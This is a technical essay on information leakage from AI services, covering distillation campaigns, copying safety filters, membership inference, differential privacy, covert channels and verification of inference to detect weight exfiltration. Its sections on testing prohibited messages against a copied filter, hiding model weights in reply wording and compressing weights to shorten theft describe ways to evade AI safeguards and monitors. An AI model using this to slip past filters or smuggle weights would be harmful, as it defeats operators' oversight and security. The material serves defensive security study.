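In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and distillation was the core of their development strategy.

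China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says the whole industry uses distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can bring large gains in areas where a lab lacks its own training methods, but that its benefits are uneven and most of it is fairly benign.

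The published figures aren't enough to settle this dispute. As EconoTimes points out, they don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the answers improved a model. The figures do show that a determined organisation can collect tens of millions of answers from a company that is trying to stop it.

### Unlimited questions to a copy

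An attacker with a good copy of a safety filter can query it as often as she likes without the operator's knowledge. Suppose the real filter suspends an account after ten blocked messages. She can test a million versions of a prohibited message on the copy and send only the most promising ones to the real filter. If one in five of those gets through, she needs about five live attempts on average, however many she made on the copy. Tamber and colleagues warn that someone could similarly use a stolen search engine model to write pages that rank higher than they deserve.

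The counting bound still holds. The copy depends on the filter only through the answers used to train it, so querying the copy reveals nothing new about the filter, but it does help the attacker use what those answers revealed. An operator who counts only five live attempts would conclude that the attacker has at most five bits and that her chance of success has grown at most 32-fold. If the copy was trained on 50,000 earlier verdicts, those count too, and the bound becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

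The copy must be accurate on the messages the attacker selects. If she searches a million messages for one that the copy allows, she will also find many that the copy allows but the real system blocks, just as the best of many scores on a hidden test is partly luck. She can check some of these messages with live queries and retrain the copy on the results. A cap on queries therefore gives the most protection before a good copy exists.

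Replacing the filter makes existing copies of it less useful, but only on inputs that the new filter classifies differently. Attackers can also update their copies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A cap per account offers little protection if the operator can't tell which accounts belong together. Anthropic would have needed a lifetime cap of about 67 exchanges per account to cut the 16 million exchanges in the February case to a tenth, and many ordinary customers would exceed that. The copiers could also have opened more accounts. They bought access from proxy services that replace banned accounts with new ones, and one such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

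Copiers can get answers without sending queries of their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes proxy services that save customers' conversations with Claude, often without the customers' knowledge, and sell the records to AI labs. Some labs also secretly forwarded their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers. The transcript an operator has to protect may therefore include answers to thousands of people who were not trying to copy anything.

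### Restricting the answers

Copying a model takes more queries when its outputs are coarser. For the linear filter, replacing scores with verdicts multiplied the number of queries by about 20. In Carlini and colleagues' attack, hiding the probabilities multiplied it by about 15. A language model still has to return text, which is what distillation requires, but an overseer can often return less because many users need only a verdict.

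A company can still withhold the most valuable part of a text. Recent Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic gives customers this reasoning only in encrypted form, which they send back with their next message so the model can continue from it. But a customer could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now rejects a request if the conversation before the reasoning has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. On several models, the encrypted reasoning also works only for the account that created it and for linked accounts, so a copier whose account Anthropic has banned can't simply continue from another.

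These rules inconvenience honest developers, who may edit or shorten long conversations to save money. Anthropic first applied them to new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, then extended the check on edited conversations to all accounts for its newest models. According to early company results reported by EconoTimes, its safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, and its classifiers blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. A 90% reduction would still leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about as many as all three February campaigns produced together.

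An operator can also conceal when a safeguard has been triggered. The three US agencies advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, to make them less useful for training. In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden interventions of this kind for some requests related to AI development. Willison (2026), a software developer, objected that the model would silently corrupt its replies to questions about chip design for machine learning. After researchers protested, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company explained its original choice: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust".

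Other overseers face the same conflict. Honest users need to know when a filter has intervened and why, but an attacker can use this information to find the filter's boundary. Attackers may also detect hidden interventions, since the US agencies report that distillers already check the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures.

### Linking accounts

Rate limits slow an attacker down, but they can also reveal information. Carlini and colleagues consider allowing fewer biased queries per prompt than an attacker needs to find the hidden width. The provider must not base this limit on the true width, or the limit would reveal it. The provider also has to count queries across all accounts, which means storing and comparing every customer's queries and creates a privacy risk for them.

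Anthropic looks for features that separate accounts have in common. One prompt typical of the February campaigns asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. The prompt is harmless on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Other clues included shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Because copiers spread their queries across AI companies and cloud platforms, the agencies recommend comparing records between them too.

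This kind of detection can work while a campaign is under way. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax still collected more than 13 million exchanges. Proxy services make detection harder by mixing the copiers' queries with those of unrelated customers. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that American companies can stop this copying.

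An overseer may be harder to protect this way than a large model, because someone copying it needs much less data. Two hundred accounts could collect the 2,000 verdicts that reveal the linear filter by sending ten ordinary messages each. Real filters are more complex, but someone interested in a single topic has to copy only the part of the boundary that concerns that topic. The operator may not see a flood of similar prompts.

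### Programs that enforce their own query budget

An operator who installs a filter on users' computers can no longer enforce a query limit. A user can copy the program, or save it before the first query and restore it whenever the query budget runs out. Ordinary software can't prevent this without trusted hardware. In *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026) propose a solution based on quantum states that nobody can copy.

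The user holds the program and a quantum token. Each run takes an input, returns an answer and moves the program to its next internal state. The token prevents the user from returning to an earlier state or splitting the program into two copies that each have a full budget of runs. The issuer can limit the user to k runs, and the size of the token grows very slowly with k. In another version, the user runs the program first and later proves to the issuer how much they have used it.

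The construction relies on one-shot signatures, a cryptographic tool in which a quantum state can sign only one message. Even the state's creator cannot make two usable states with the same serial number, so users can make new tokens themselves without gaining extra runs.

The security proof also assumes an idealised oracle, which everyone can query but nobody can look inside. Real software could approximate the oracle with obfuscation, which makes a program extremely hard to understand while keeping it working. The proof doesn't cover obfuscation, and Liu and colleagues leave constructions without the idealised oracle to future work. Users would also need quantum computers able to store and process the tokens.

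A yes/no filter may be a particularly poor fit. The guarantee limits "effective" queries, in which the user retains knowledge of an input and its output. Someone with a quantum computer can run a program, learn part of the result and then undo the run. If the answer is almost certain in advance, reading it hardly disturbs the token. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier construction of one-time programs is meaningful only for functions with highly random outputs. A language model that chooses its words partly at random might meet that condition, but a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same message would not.

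Even a perfect version would enforce only a single program's budget. A company that obtained 24,000 programs under different names could still pool their answers and train a copy of the model.

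## Finding out what a model was trained on

Instead of copying a model, an attacker may want to know which data the developer used to train it. In membership inference, she takes a particular example, such as a patient's record, and tries to work out from the model's answers whether it was in the training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who finds that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

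### Comparing the model with reference models

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, where the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The simplest attack therefore guesses that any example with a low loss is a member of the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, because some images are so easy that a model does well on them whether or not it was trained on them.

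Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), takes the difficulty of each example into account:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the training data and trains many reference models, half of them with the example and half without it.
2. She records the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct answer, and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
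3. She fits one bell curve to the models that saw the example and another to those that didn't.
4. She queries the target model and divides the height of the first curve at its score by the height of the second. A large ratio is evidence of membership.

Suppose a photo's scores average 6 among models trained on it and 3 among models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 5.5 (a probability of 99.6%) from the target model is then about 20 times as likely if the photo was in its training data as if it wasn't. For an easy photo that averages 6 in both groups, the same score is no evidence either way.

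The attacker doesn't need any of the real training data. Carlini and colleagues tested a simplified version of the attack and found that it worked equally well when the reference models shared no training images with the target. It worked less well when the reference models' images came from a different source than the target's.

### Why false alarms matter

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this threat. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

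Researchers fix a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members that an attack wrongly calls members, and report the true-positive rate, the share of members that it finds. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories. In 2017, Shokri and colleagues had introduced reference models and used them to train a second neural network to recognise members. When Carlini and colleagues repeated that attack, it found only 0.3% and 1.6% of members at the same false-positive rate, although its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to LiRA's (59.6% against 63.8%).

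Even one false alarm per thousand non-members may be too many if members are rare. At LiRA's rates on CIFAR-10, about 99% of the examples it flags are members if half of the candidates are members, but this falls to 46% if only one candidate in a hundred is a member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that researchers have overstated the attack's effectiveness, partly for this reason. Standard measures against overfitting also removed much of LiRA's advantage without making the models less useful. The study still found LiRA useful for ranking examples by risk.

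### Large language models

Running LiRA against a language model takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many other models for comparison. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They drew each training set at random from a fixed collection of web texts, so each text was in about half of the sets. The largest collection had 100 million texts. Each attack used 128 reference models.

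They mainly report the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | one pass through the data | 0.699 |
| 302 million | one pass | 0.689 |
| 489 million | one pass | 0.547 |
| 1,018 million | one pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million | one pass | 0.620 |
| 44 million | two passes through half the data | 0.744 |
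| 140 million | ten passes | 0.797 |

Developers often train large models on their data in a single pass, and in that setting the attack was clearly better than guessing but not reliable. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the training data were actually there. The attack worked much better on average when models trained repeatedly on the same text, though not at the lowest false-positive rates. Larger models were also more vulnerable when the amount of data stayed the same.

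Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for attacks that needed much less compute. Hayes and colleagues explain that the non-members in those studies were texts from after the model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer texts.

Membership inference also differs from recovering the training data. Prompting the model with a text's opening words was not a practical way to extract any of the 713 texts. The easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

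In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) attack classifiers by comparing each example's likelihood ratio with those of examples outside the training data. They report over 25% more true positives than strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. For language models, *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that evidence of membership is still hard to isolate because the training sets are huge and the examples inside and outside them are similar.

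### Asking again

Repeating a query adds no evidence if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but varying the example can add some. Developers often train image classifiers on mirrored and shifted copies of each image, so the model's answers to those copies may also be evidence that the image was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues measured how querying such copies affects LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

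| Queries per image | Members found |
|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 5.6% |
| 2 (with the mirror image) | 7.5% |
| 18 (mirrored and shifted) | 8.4% |
| 162 (all variations used in training) | 8.4% |

The second query brought most of the improvement, and the last 144 brought none. All the queries go to the same trained model, so after a few the attacker knows how it responds to the image, but she still can't tell how much of that response is due to chance in training.

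If an operator adds fresh noise to each score, repeating a query becomes useful again, because the attacker can average the noise away, as with noisy counts from a database. A chatbot that chooses its words at random has the same weakness, because the attacker can estimate how probable each word is from repeated samples.

An attacker can keep gathering evidence by asking about many related examples. Suppose she wants to know whether a developer used a certain collection of 100 texts, and the AUC for a single text is only 0.6. If the scores follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the average score of the collection has an AUC of about 0.99. Errors on texts from the same source are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

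### One-word answers

Membership inference doesn't require scores. If the attacker knows the correct label, she can guess that every example the model classifies correctly is a member. This takes one query, and with equal numbers of members and non-members its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data)/2.

A model that is right about all of its training data and 60% of new data therefore gives this attack an accuracy of 70%.

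Choquette-Choo and colleagues improved on it by measuring how far an example lies from the decision boundary. A model is usually more confident about its training examples, so they tend to lie further from the boundary and need a larger change to alter the verdict. The attacker starts from an input with a different verdict and moves along the boundary towards the example until she can't get closer. For a linear classifier, this distance gives her the same information as the confidence score.

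With about 2,500 queries per example, this attack matched an attack that used the scores. On CIFAR-100, their accuracies were 88.0% and 88.1%, compared with 83.5% for the one-query attack. MemGuard is a defence that disguises the scores without changing any verdict. On a dataset of purchases, it reduced the accuracy of the attack that uses scores from 86.1% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A verdict-only attack with 10,000 queries per example stayed at 87.4%.

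These experiments show that hiding the scores is not an adequate defence, but they don't show that an attacker can confidently identify members of a well-trained model's training set. The researchers deliberately used small training sets, which made the models overfit heavily, and they mainly measured average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) points out that attacks of this kind usually need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates.

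### A limit on every attack

Differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, gives a bound that doesn't depend on the attacker's method. Consider all the transcripts after which she would call the example a member. If it was in the training data, the probability of such a transcript is her true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is her false-positive rate. The definition therefore says directly that

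true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

The table shows the limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ = 0.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 8 | no useful limit |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%. Applying the definition to non-members gives 99.97%, which is hardly more useful. Also, δ must be well below the false-positive rate, since a δ of 0.1% would by itself allow another 0.1% of members to be found.

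*Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relationship in reverse to test privacy claims. For example, an attack that finds 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% shows that ε is at least ln(84), or about 4.4, if δ is zero. A failed attack doesn't show that ε is small, because a better attack might succeed.

The bound applies to one example at a time. Das and Mishra (2024) note in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* that ε grows in proportion to the size of a group. An ε of 1 for each text therefore becomes 100 for a collection of 100 texts, which is too large to give useful protection.

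### Protecting the training or the answers

A developer can apply differential privacy while training the model. One common method limits how much any single example can influence each update to the parameters, then adds noise to the update. Nothing that anyone calculates from the finished model can weaken the privacy guarantee, so it holds regardless of the number of queries, even if the developer publishes the parameters.

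Private training lowers accuracy. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy close to that of an unprotected model, ε rose above 100. They got much better results by starting from a model trained on other, non-private data and using private training only to adapt it.

The alternative, private prediction, leaves the model unprotected and adds noise to each answer. In PATE, a well-known example, the developer divides the data among a few hundred "teacher" models, which vote on each query. The system adds noise to the vote counts before announcing the winner. Each training example influences only one teacher and therefore at most one vote per query.

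Repeated queries can still reveal that vote. Suppose 250 teachers are evenly split between "allowed" and "blocked", and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. If one teacher switches its vote to "blocked", the share of "blocked" answers rises from 50% to 51.4%. One answer reveals almost nothing about this change, but an attacker with 10,000 answers can typically estimate the share to within half a percentage point. Chadha and colleagues found far more leakage when an attacker repeated one well-chosen query than when the queries were ordinary. Storing and reusing answers limits this attack, as it does with a database.

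Private prediction therefore needs a privacy budget, and each answer becomes less reliable as the number of queries grows. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) tested a voting method with 256 models. By the paper's formula, if all 256 models agreed, a yes/no filter using this method with a total ε of 1 and δ = 0 would return their answer 93% of the time if the privacy budget had to cover 100 queries, but only 56% of the time if it had to cover 1,000.

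Van der Maaten and Hannun compared this method with private training at ε = 1. For simple models that recognise handwritten digits, private training was more accurate from about 80 queries when δ was zero. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, with a small δ, it was more accurate from about five queries. Neither method did well on CIFAR-10. An unprotected network reached 86.6%, and even at ε = 5 the best private network was at least 30% worse. They note that their accounting may be too pessimistic about private prediction. PATE's accounting, for example, assigns a smaller privacy loss to a query on which most teachers agree.

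PATE can also avoid holding a noisy vote on every query. The teachers label a limited set of ordinary queries, and the developer trains a "student" model on the noisy labels. The student can then answer any number of queries with no further privacy loss, because it never uses the private data directly.

*Private Everlasting Prediction* (Naor, Nissim and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a system could answer unlimited queries without releasing a private model. It proves that a system relying only on its original training data needs at least as much data as private training does. For some simple tasks, such as learning a cut-off that may lie anywhere on a continuous scale, no amount of data is enough.

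Their solution is to learn from the queries too. The system trains many classifiers on separate parts of its data and answers each query by a private majority vote. Before the budget runs out, it corrects the labels it gave the queries and uses the relabeled queries as the training data for the next round. The guarantee protects both the original data and the queries, even if an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

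But the answers remain accurate only if the queries resemble the original data. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, warns that a few unusual queries could ruin the system for everyone. His general remedy tolerates a large share of hostile queries but needs much more initial data, roughly a thousand times more if 10% of queries are genuine and the target error rate is 1%. In the earlier design, the amount of initial data needed also grows slowly with the total number of queries. Stemmer removes this dependence by relaxing the definition of privacy.

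| Method | Does the guarantee survive unlimited queries? |
|---|---|
| Private training | yes |
| Noise on every answer | no, the budget runs out |
| PATE with a student model | yes, for queries to the student |
| Private everlasting prediction | yes, but accuracy requires enough genuine queries |

Private training is the simplest choice for a filter that anyone can query, since people looking for gaps will send it many unusual messages.

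### The training examples of an overseer

The experiments above tested ordinary classifiers and language models, so applying their results to overseers is an inference. If a developer trains a filter on known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), the training examples show which attacks the developer knew about. An attacker with an unpublished jailbreak could use membership inference to find out whether the developer had discovered it.

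Two findings suggest that an attacker could tell whether a filter was trained on a particular jailbreak. Carlini and colleagues found that unusual or mislabelled training images were much easier to detect than typical ones, and a new jailbreak may also be unusual. Developers can also build filters by adapting public language models, which lets attackers compare a filter with the original model. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) make this kind of comparison, focusing on words to which the model gives a low probability. They find that these words give stronger evidence that a text was in the training data than averages over the whole text do.

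For many attackers, knowing whether an example was in the filter's training data is less useful than knowing the filter's verdict on a message. Someone who wants to get a message past the filter can send it and see whether the filter blocks it. A label-only membership test may need thousands of queries close to the decision boundary. The filter would block many of these, so a rule that suspends accounts after a few blocked messages would make the test difficult. The attacker could instead run the test on a copy of the filter. Chadha and colleagues note that training a second model on the first one's answers may not reduce the leakage.

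Private training would limit this kind of inference but also make the filter slower to learn about new attacks. Suppose a filter trained without any example of a new jailbreak has a 10% chance of blocking it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one example to the training data can raise this chance to at most 27%. If the developer adds three variants, ε for the three together is 3 and the limit rises to about 95%, but an attacker can also detect more easily that the developer knew about the jailbreak.

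## Limits on covert channels, from 1980s computers to AI data centres

In the cases so far, the operator controlled the system that gave the answers. Leaks are harder to limit if an outsider controls part of the system, because the outsider can use that part to choose what each answer reveals. Suppose an attacker wants to steal the weights (parameters) of a company's language model. Customers can recover only a small part of the weights through the model's interface. An attacker who takes over the server that runs the model can't send the weights out openly if the company inspects outgoing traffic, but can hide them in the wording of ordinary replies.

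A covert channel is any way to send information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing or word choice. Researchers have studied these channels since the 1970s. They could seldom remove every channel from a useful computer, so they began to limit how many bits each one could carry.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can safely run someone else's program on confidential data. She can stop the program from reading her other files, but it needs some of her data to do its job and may pass that data to its owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He pointed out that a customer can complain about wrong results, whereas a leak usually leaves no evidence.

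An operating system can stop a dishonest program from writing the data to a file or sending its owner a message. But the program can use less obvious routes, such as encoding data in the amount it bills for the service, which the owner has to see. If the bill may be anything from $10.00 to $20.23, it has 1,024 possible values and can carry ten bits.

Some computers also prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. The confined program can open a certain file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. Another program that belongs to the owner tries to open the same file and learns the bit from whether it succeeds. Lampson showed how two more files can serve as clocks, letting the programs exchange a long stream of bits.

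Even a program that shares no files can slow the computer down by using the disk heavily, and another program can notice the change in speed. Other users affect the speed too, but this noise doesn't protect the customer. As Lampson noted, information theory provides codes that can send a message reliably through any nonzero effect, however small. A smaller effect only slows the transmission.

Researchers now distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, such as the open file, the sender changes something in the system that the receiver can detect directly. In a timing channel, such as the varying speed, the receiver measures how long something takes.

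Lampson proposed letting the customer set in advance everything the owner might observe, including the bill and the running time. The operating system would then enforce these choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or making unnecessary disk reads. He conceded that this could take substantial resources and mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the capacity of the covert channels.

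### One bit per second

The US Defense Department took up this alternative in 1985 in its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The criteria covered computers that handle both secret and less secret data, where a program with access to the secrets might signal to one without. Many formal models of the time could show whether information flowed between two programs but not how fast. Millen (1987) noted this and used Shannon's theory of communication to measure the rate.

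The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a rate above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and nobody should call a computer secure if it can leak data as fast as a terminal normally displays them. It accepts channels below one bit per second in most settings. Some slow channels are so deeply built into a system that removing them would badly reduce its performance. The chapter also recommends that the system be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can discover a leak and respond.

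| Rate | Time to send a 128-bit key | Data per day | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 1.3 seconds | about 1.1 megabytes | about 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | about 2 minutes | about 11 kilobytes | about 250,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | about 21 minutes | about 1.1 kilobytes | about 2.5 million years |

At one bit per second, an attacker can steal about four pages of text a day. This is slow for stealing a whole archive, but an attacker who already has an encrypted copy may need only the 128-bit key to read it.

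### Short secrets

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) argued that designers cannot completely eliminate covert channels from practical high-security systems. For example, a program that sends data to a more secret part of a database needs confirmation that the data arrived. If the secret part controls when it confirms, it can signal to the program by confirming early or late. If it never confirms, data may be lost without anyone noticing.

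Adding noise weakens a channel but can also make the system less useful. Moskowitz and Kang analysed a database that stores an update only if every user agrees. A dishonest user with access to secrets can send a 1 by refusing an update and a 0 by agreeing to it, and an accomplice sees whether the update goes through. The system can disturb this signal by adding random refusals. If each of 13 other users refuses 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits. But if everyone is honest and refuses at that rate, storing an update takes about five attempts on average. With 30% refusals, the capacity falls to 0.005 bits and an update takes about 210 attempts. In both cases the channel can still leak roughly one bit in the time an honest user needs to store one update.

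The two researchers had developed a better compromise for confirmations, called the pump. It stores each incoming message in a buffer and confirms receipt itself, after a random delay based on how quickly the secret part has recently responded. They report that this reduces the leak without slowing the system when both sides work at about the same speed.

Their main objection to the usual analysis was that capacity describes a long-run average. They imagined a noiseless channel that takes one tick of a clock to send the first bit, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. The average rate approaches zero as the message gets longer, so the capacity is zero, yet the channel delivers four bits perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that sent 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity.

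Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It sets how long a message the channel may send, how quickly and how accurately. An operator might tolerate a channel that takes a week to send ten bits but reject one that sends them in a second, or might decide that a message with many errors is harmless. The limits can be stricter for more sensitive secrets.

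### Upload limits for model weights

The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up one terabyte. Their size allows a simple defence against theft called an upload limit, which caps the total amount of data that may leave the computers holding them. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Anthropic uses such limits.

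A company can set a low cap on logs and on connections for its own staff, but it can't cap the model's replies below what its customers need. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day. A cap high enough for that text would also let a one-terabyte model out in a day. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest level of protection, prohibits external connections to the network where a model is developed and deployed, but a company with a public chatbot needs some way to send out the replies.

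An AI data centre could compress its replies and lower its cap on outgoing data accordingly. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) studied how far replies can be compressed if the receiver has a small language model to help decompress them. Language models can compress ordinary text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. If the large model first shortens its reply, the compressed result is about 3% of the original size. At that rate, a terabyte of daily replies becomes 30 gigabytes, and stealing a terabyte under the lower cap would take 33 days.

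The same researchers tested a more extreme method, in which a small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and then asked a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about its solution. Haiku's questions follow from the problem and the earlier answers, so only Opus's ten answers, of one bit each, have to leave the data centre. On problems that Haiku had failed but a larger Claude model had solved, the method corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Much of the gain came from giving Haiku more time to think. On one test of school mathematics, Haiku corrected 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. On a harder mathematics test, it did slightly better without Opus. Ten bits would therefore be a poor substitute for a full reply for most customers.

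### Regenerating the replies

A thief can use steganography to hide data inside innocent-looking text. If "big" and "large" are equally likely at some point in a model's reply, a compromised server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. A filter that looks for strings of digits or improbable words won't catch this. Rinberg and colleagues cite a theorem that, if standard cryptography is secure, there is steganography that any efficient detector would flag only slightly more often than honest text. They therefore try to remove most of the server's freedom to choose words.

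The software that picks each token from the model's probabilities uses random numbers computed from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same numbers. Someone who knows the prompt, the model and the seed can work out which token an honest server would have picked, even when several tokens were equally probable.

In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, reply and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and feeds each prompt and reply into its own copy of the model to calculate which token should appear at each position. This is typically three to ten times faster than generating the reply, because the server processes all the positions at once.

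The results don't match perfectly even if the first server is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions can vary with the hardware and the number of other requests. These tiny differences occasionally change which token is chosen. In the experiments, the prompt and seed effectively fixed about 98% of tokens. At the remaining 2%, which the researchers call branching points, rounding could lead to more than one token. The verification server estimates how likely each token is to result from such differences and flags those that are too unlikely.

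Rinberg and colleagues define security by means of a game:

1. The attacker prepares a strategy for a sender inside the data centre and a receiver outside.
2. The sender gets a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and a random seed. It writes a reply.
3. A "warden" who knows the seed inspects the reply. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise the receiver reads the reply and tries to reconstruct the string. The attacker wins if every bit is correct.

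If the warden would accept S different replies, the attacker wins with probability at most S/2^n. This is the counting bound again, with accepted replies in place of transcripts and a 2^−n chance of success by blind guessing. The bound holds however clever the hiding method is, and whether or not the receiver has a copy of the seed.

Suppose a reply has 500 tokens, and the warden accepts either of two tokens at ten positions but only one token at each of the others. The warden then accepts 2^10 different replies, so the sender can hide ten bits. If the sender could use any token at every position, it could send about 17 bits per token, or about 8,500 bits in total.

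To estimate the limit for real models, the researchers generated replies of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. They tested four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. At each position they counted the tokens that the check would accept, took the logarithm and added up the results. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the maximum information could get through, while the check wrongly flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens. (The abstract gives the rate as 10⁻² without a percent sign, which would be 1%.)

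A terabyte of text a day is roughly 250 billion tokens, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag about 25 million honest tokens a day if every reply were checked. The operator therefore has to combine the results for many tokens before accusing anyone, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to do this. Checking a sample is enough to detect a careless attacker. If 1% of messages contain forbidden tokens, a random sample of 460 messages has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. An attacker who uses only acceptable tokens never triggers the check, and the limit of 0.5% applies to her.

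The experiments used ordinary prompts, but an attacker who controls some customer accounts can look for prompts with unusually many branching points. The researchers leave this to future work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can simulate a chip's rounding decisions and reproduce its results exactly. A verifier could then reject any token that differs from the expected one, which could leave less room for hiding data.

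### How long a theft would take

With no check, a server that sends a terabyte a day could transmit a one-terabyte model in one day. If only 0.5% of the output can carry hidden data, the server can send 5 gigabytes of the model a day and needs 200 days to send all of it. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a slowdown of more than 200 times.

That figure compares the check with no inspection at all. An operator who already filters out unnatural text starts with a lower leak rate. Ordinary text compresses to about a tenth of its size, and natural-looking text can't hide much more data than its compressed size, so about 100 gigabytes a day could still leak. Replaying the seeds then slows the theft from ten days to 200, a factor of about 20.

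Attackers can compress the weights too. Normal compression has to leave a model able to run quickly, but a thief can spend weeks restoring the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns. They repeated this for the remaining errors, then trained the restored model on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. They report shrinking a 1.5-billion-parameter model 16-fold while losing only 1.6% on a test of general knowledge. A model with random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the restored model's knowledge came from the compressed weights.

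Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be compressible 100-fold or more, though the evidence for this is weaker. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the weights stayed close to the originals at 160-fold compression, but that doesn't show how well the restored model would work.

| Rule for the output | Hidden data per day | 1 terabyte | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
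| Anything may leave | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| Text must look natural | about 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Tokens must fit the seed | up to 5 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |

The savings are smaller if the company already stores its model in compressed form. But a 16-fold reduction would undo most of the protection from the seed check. An attacker would then need about as long to steal the weights as she would to steal the uncompressed weights through natural-looking text.

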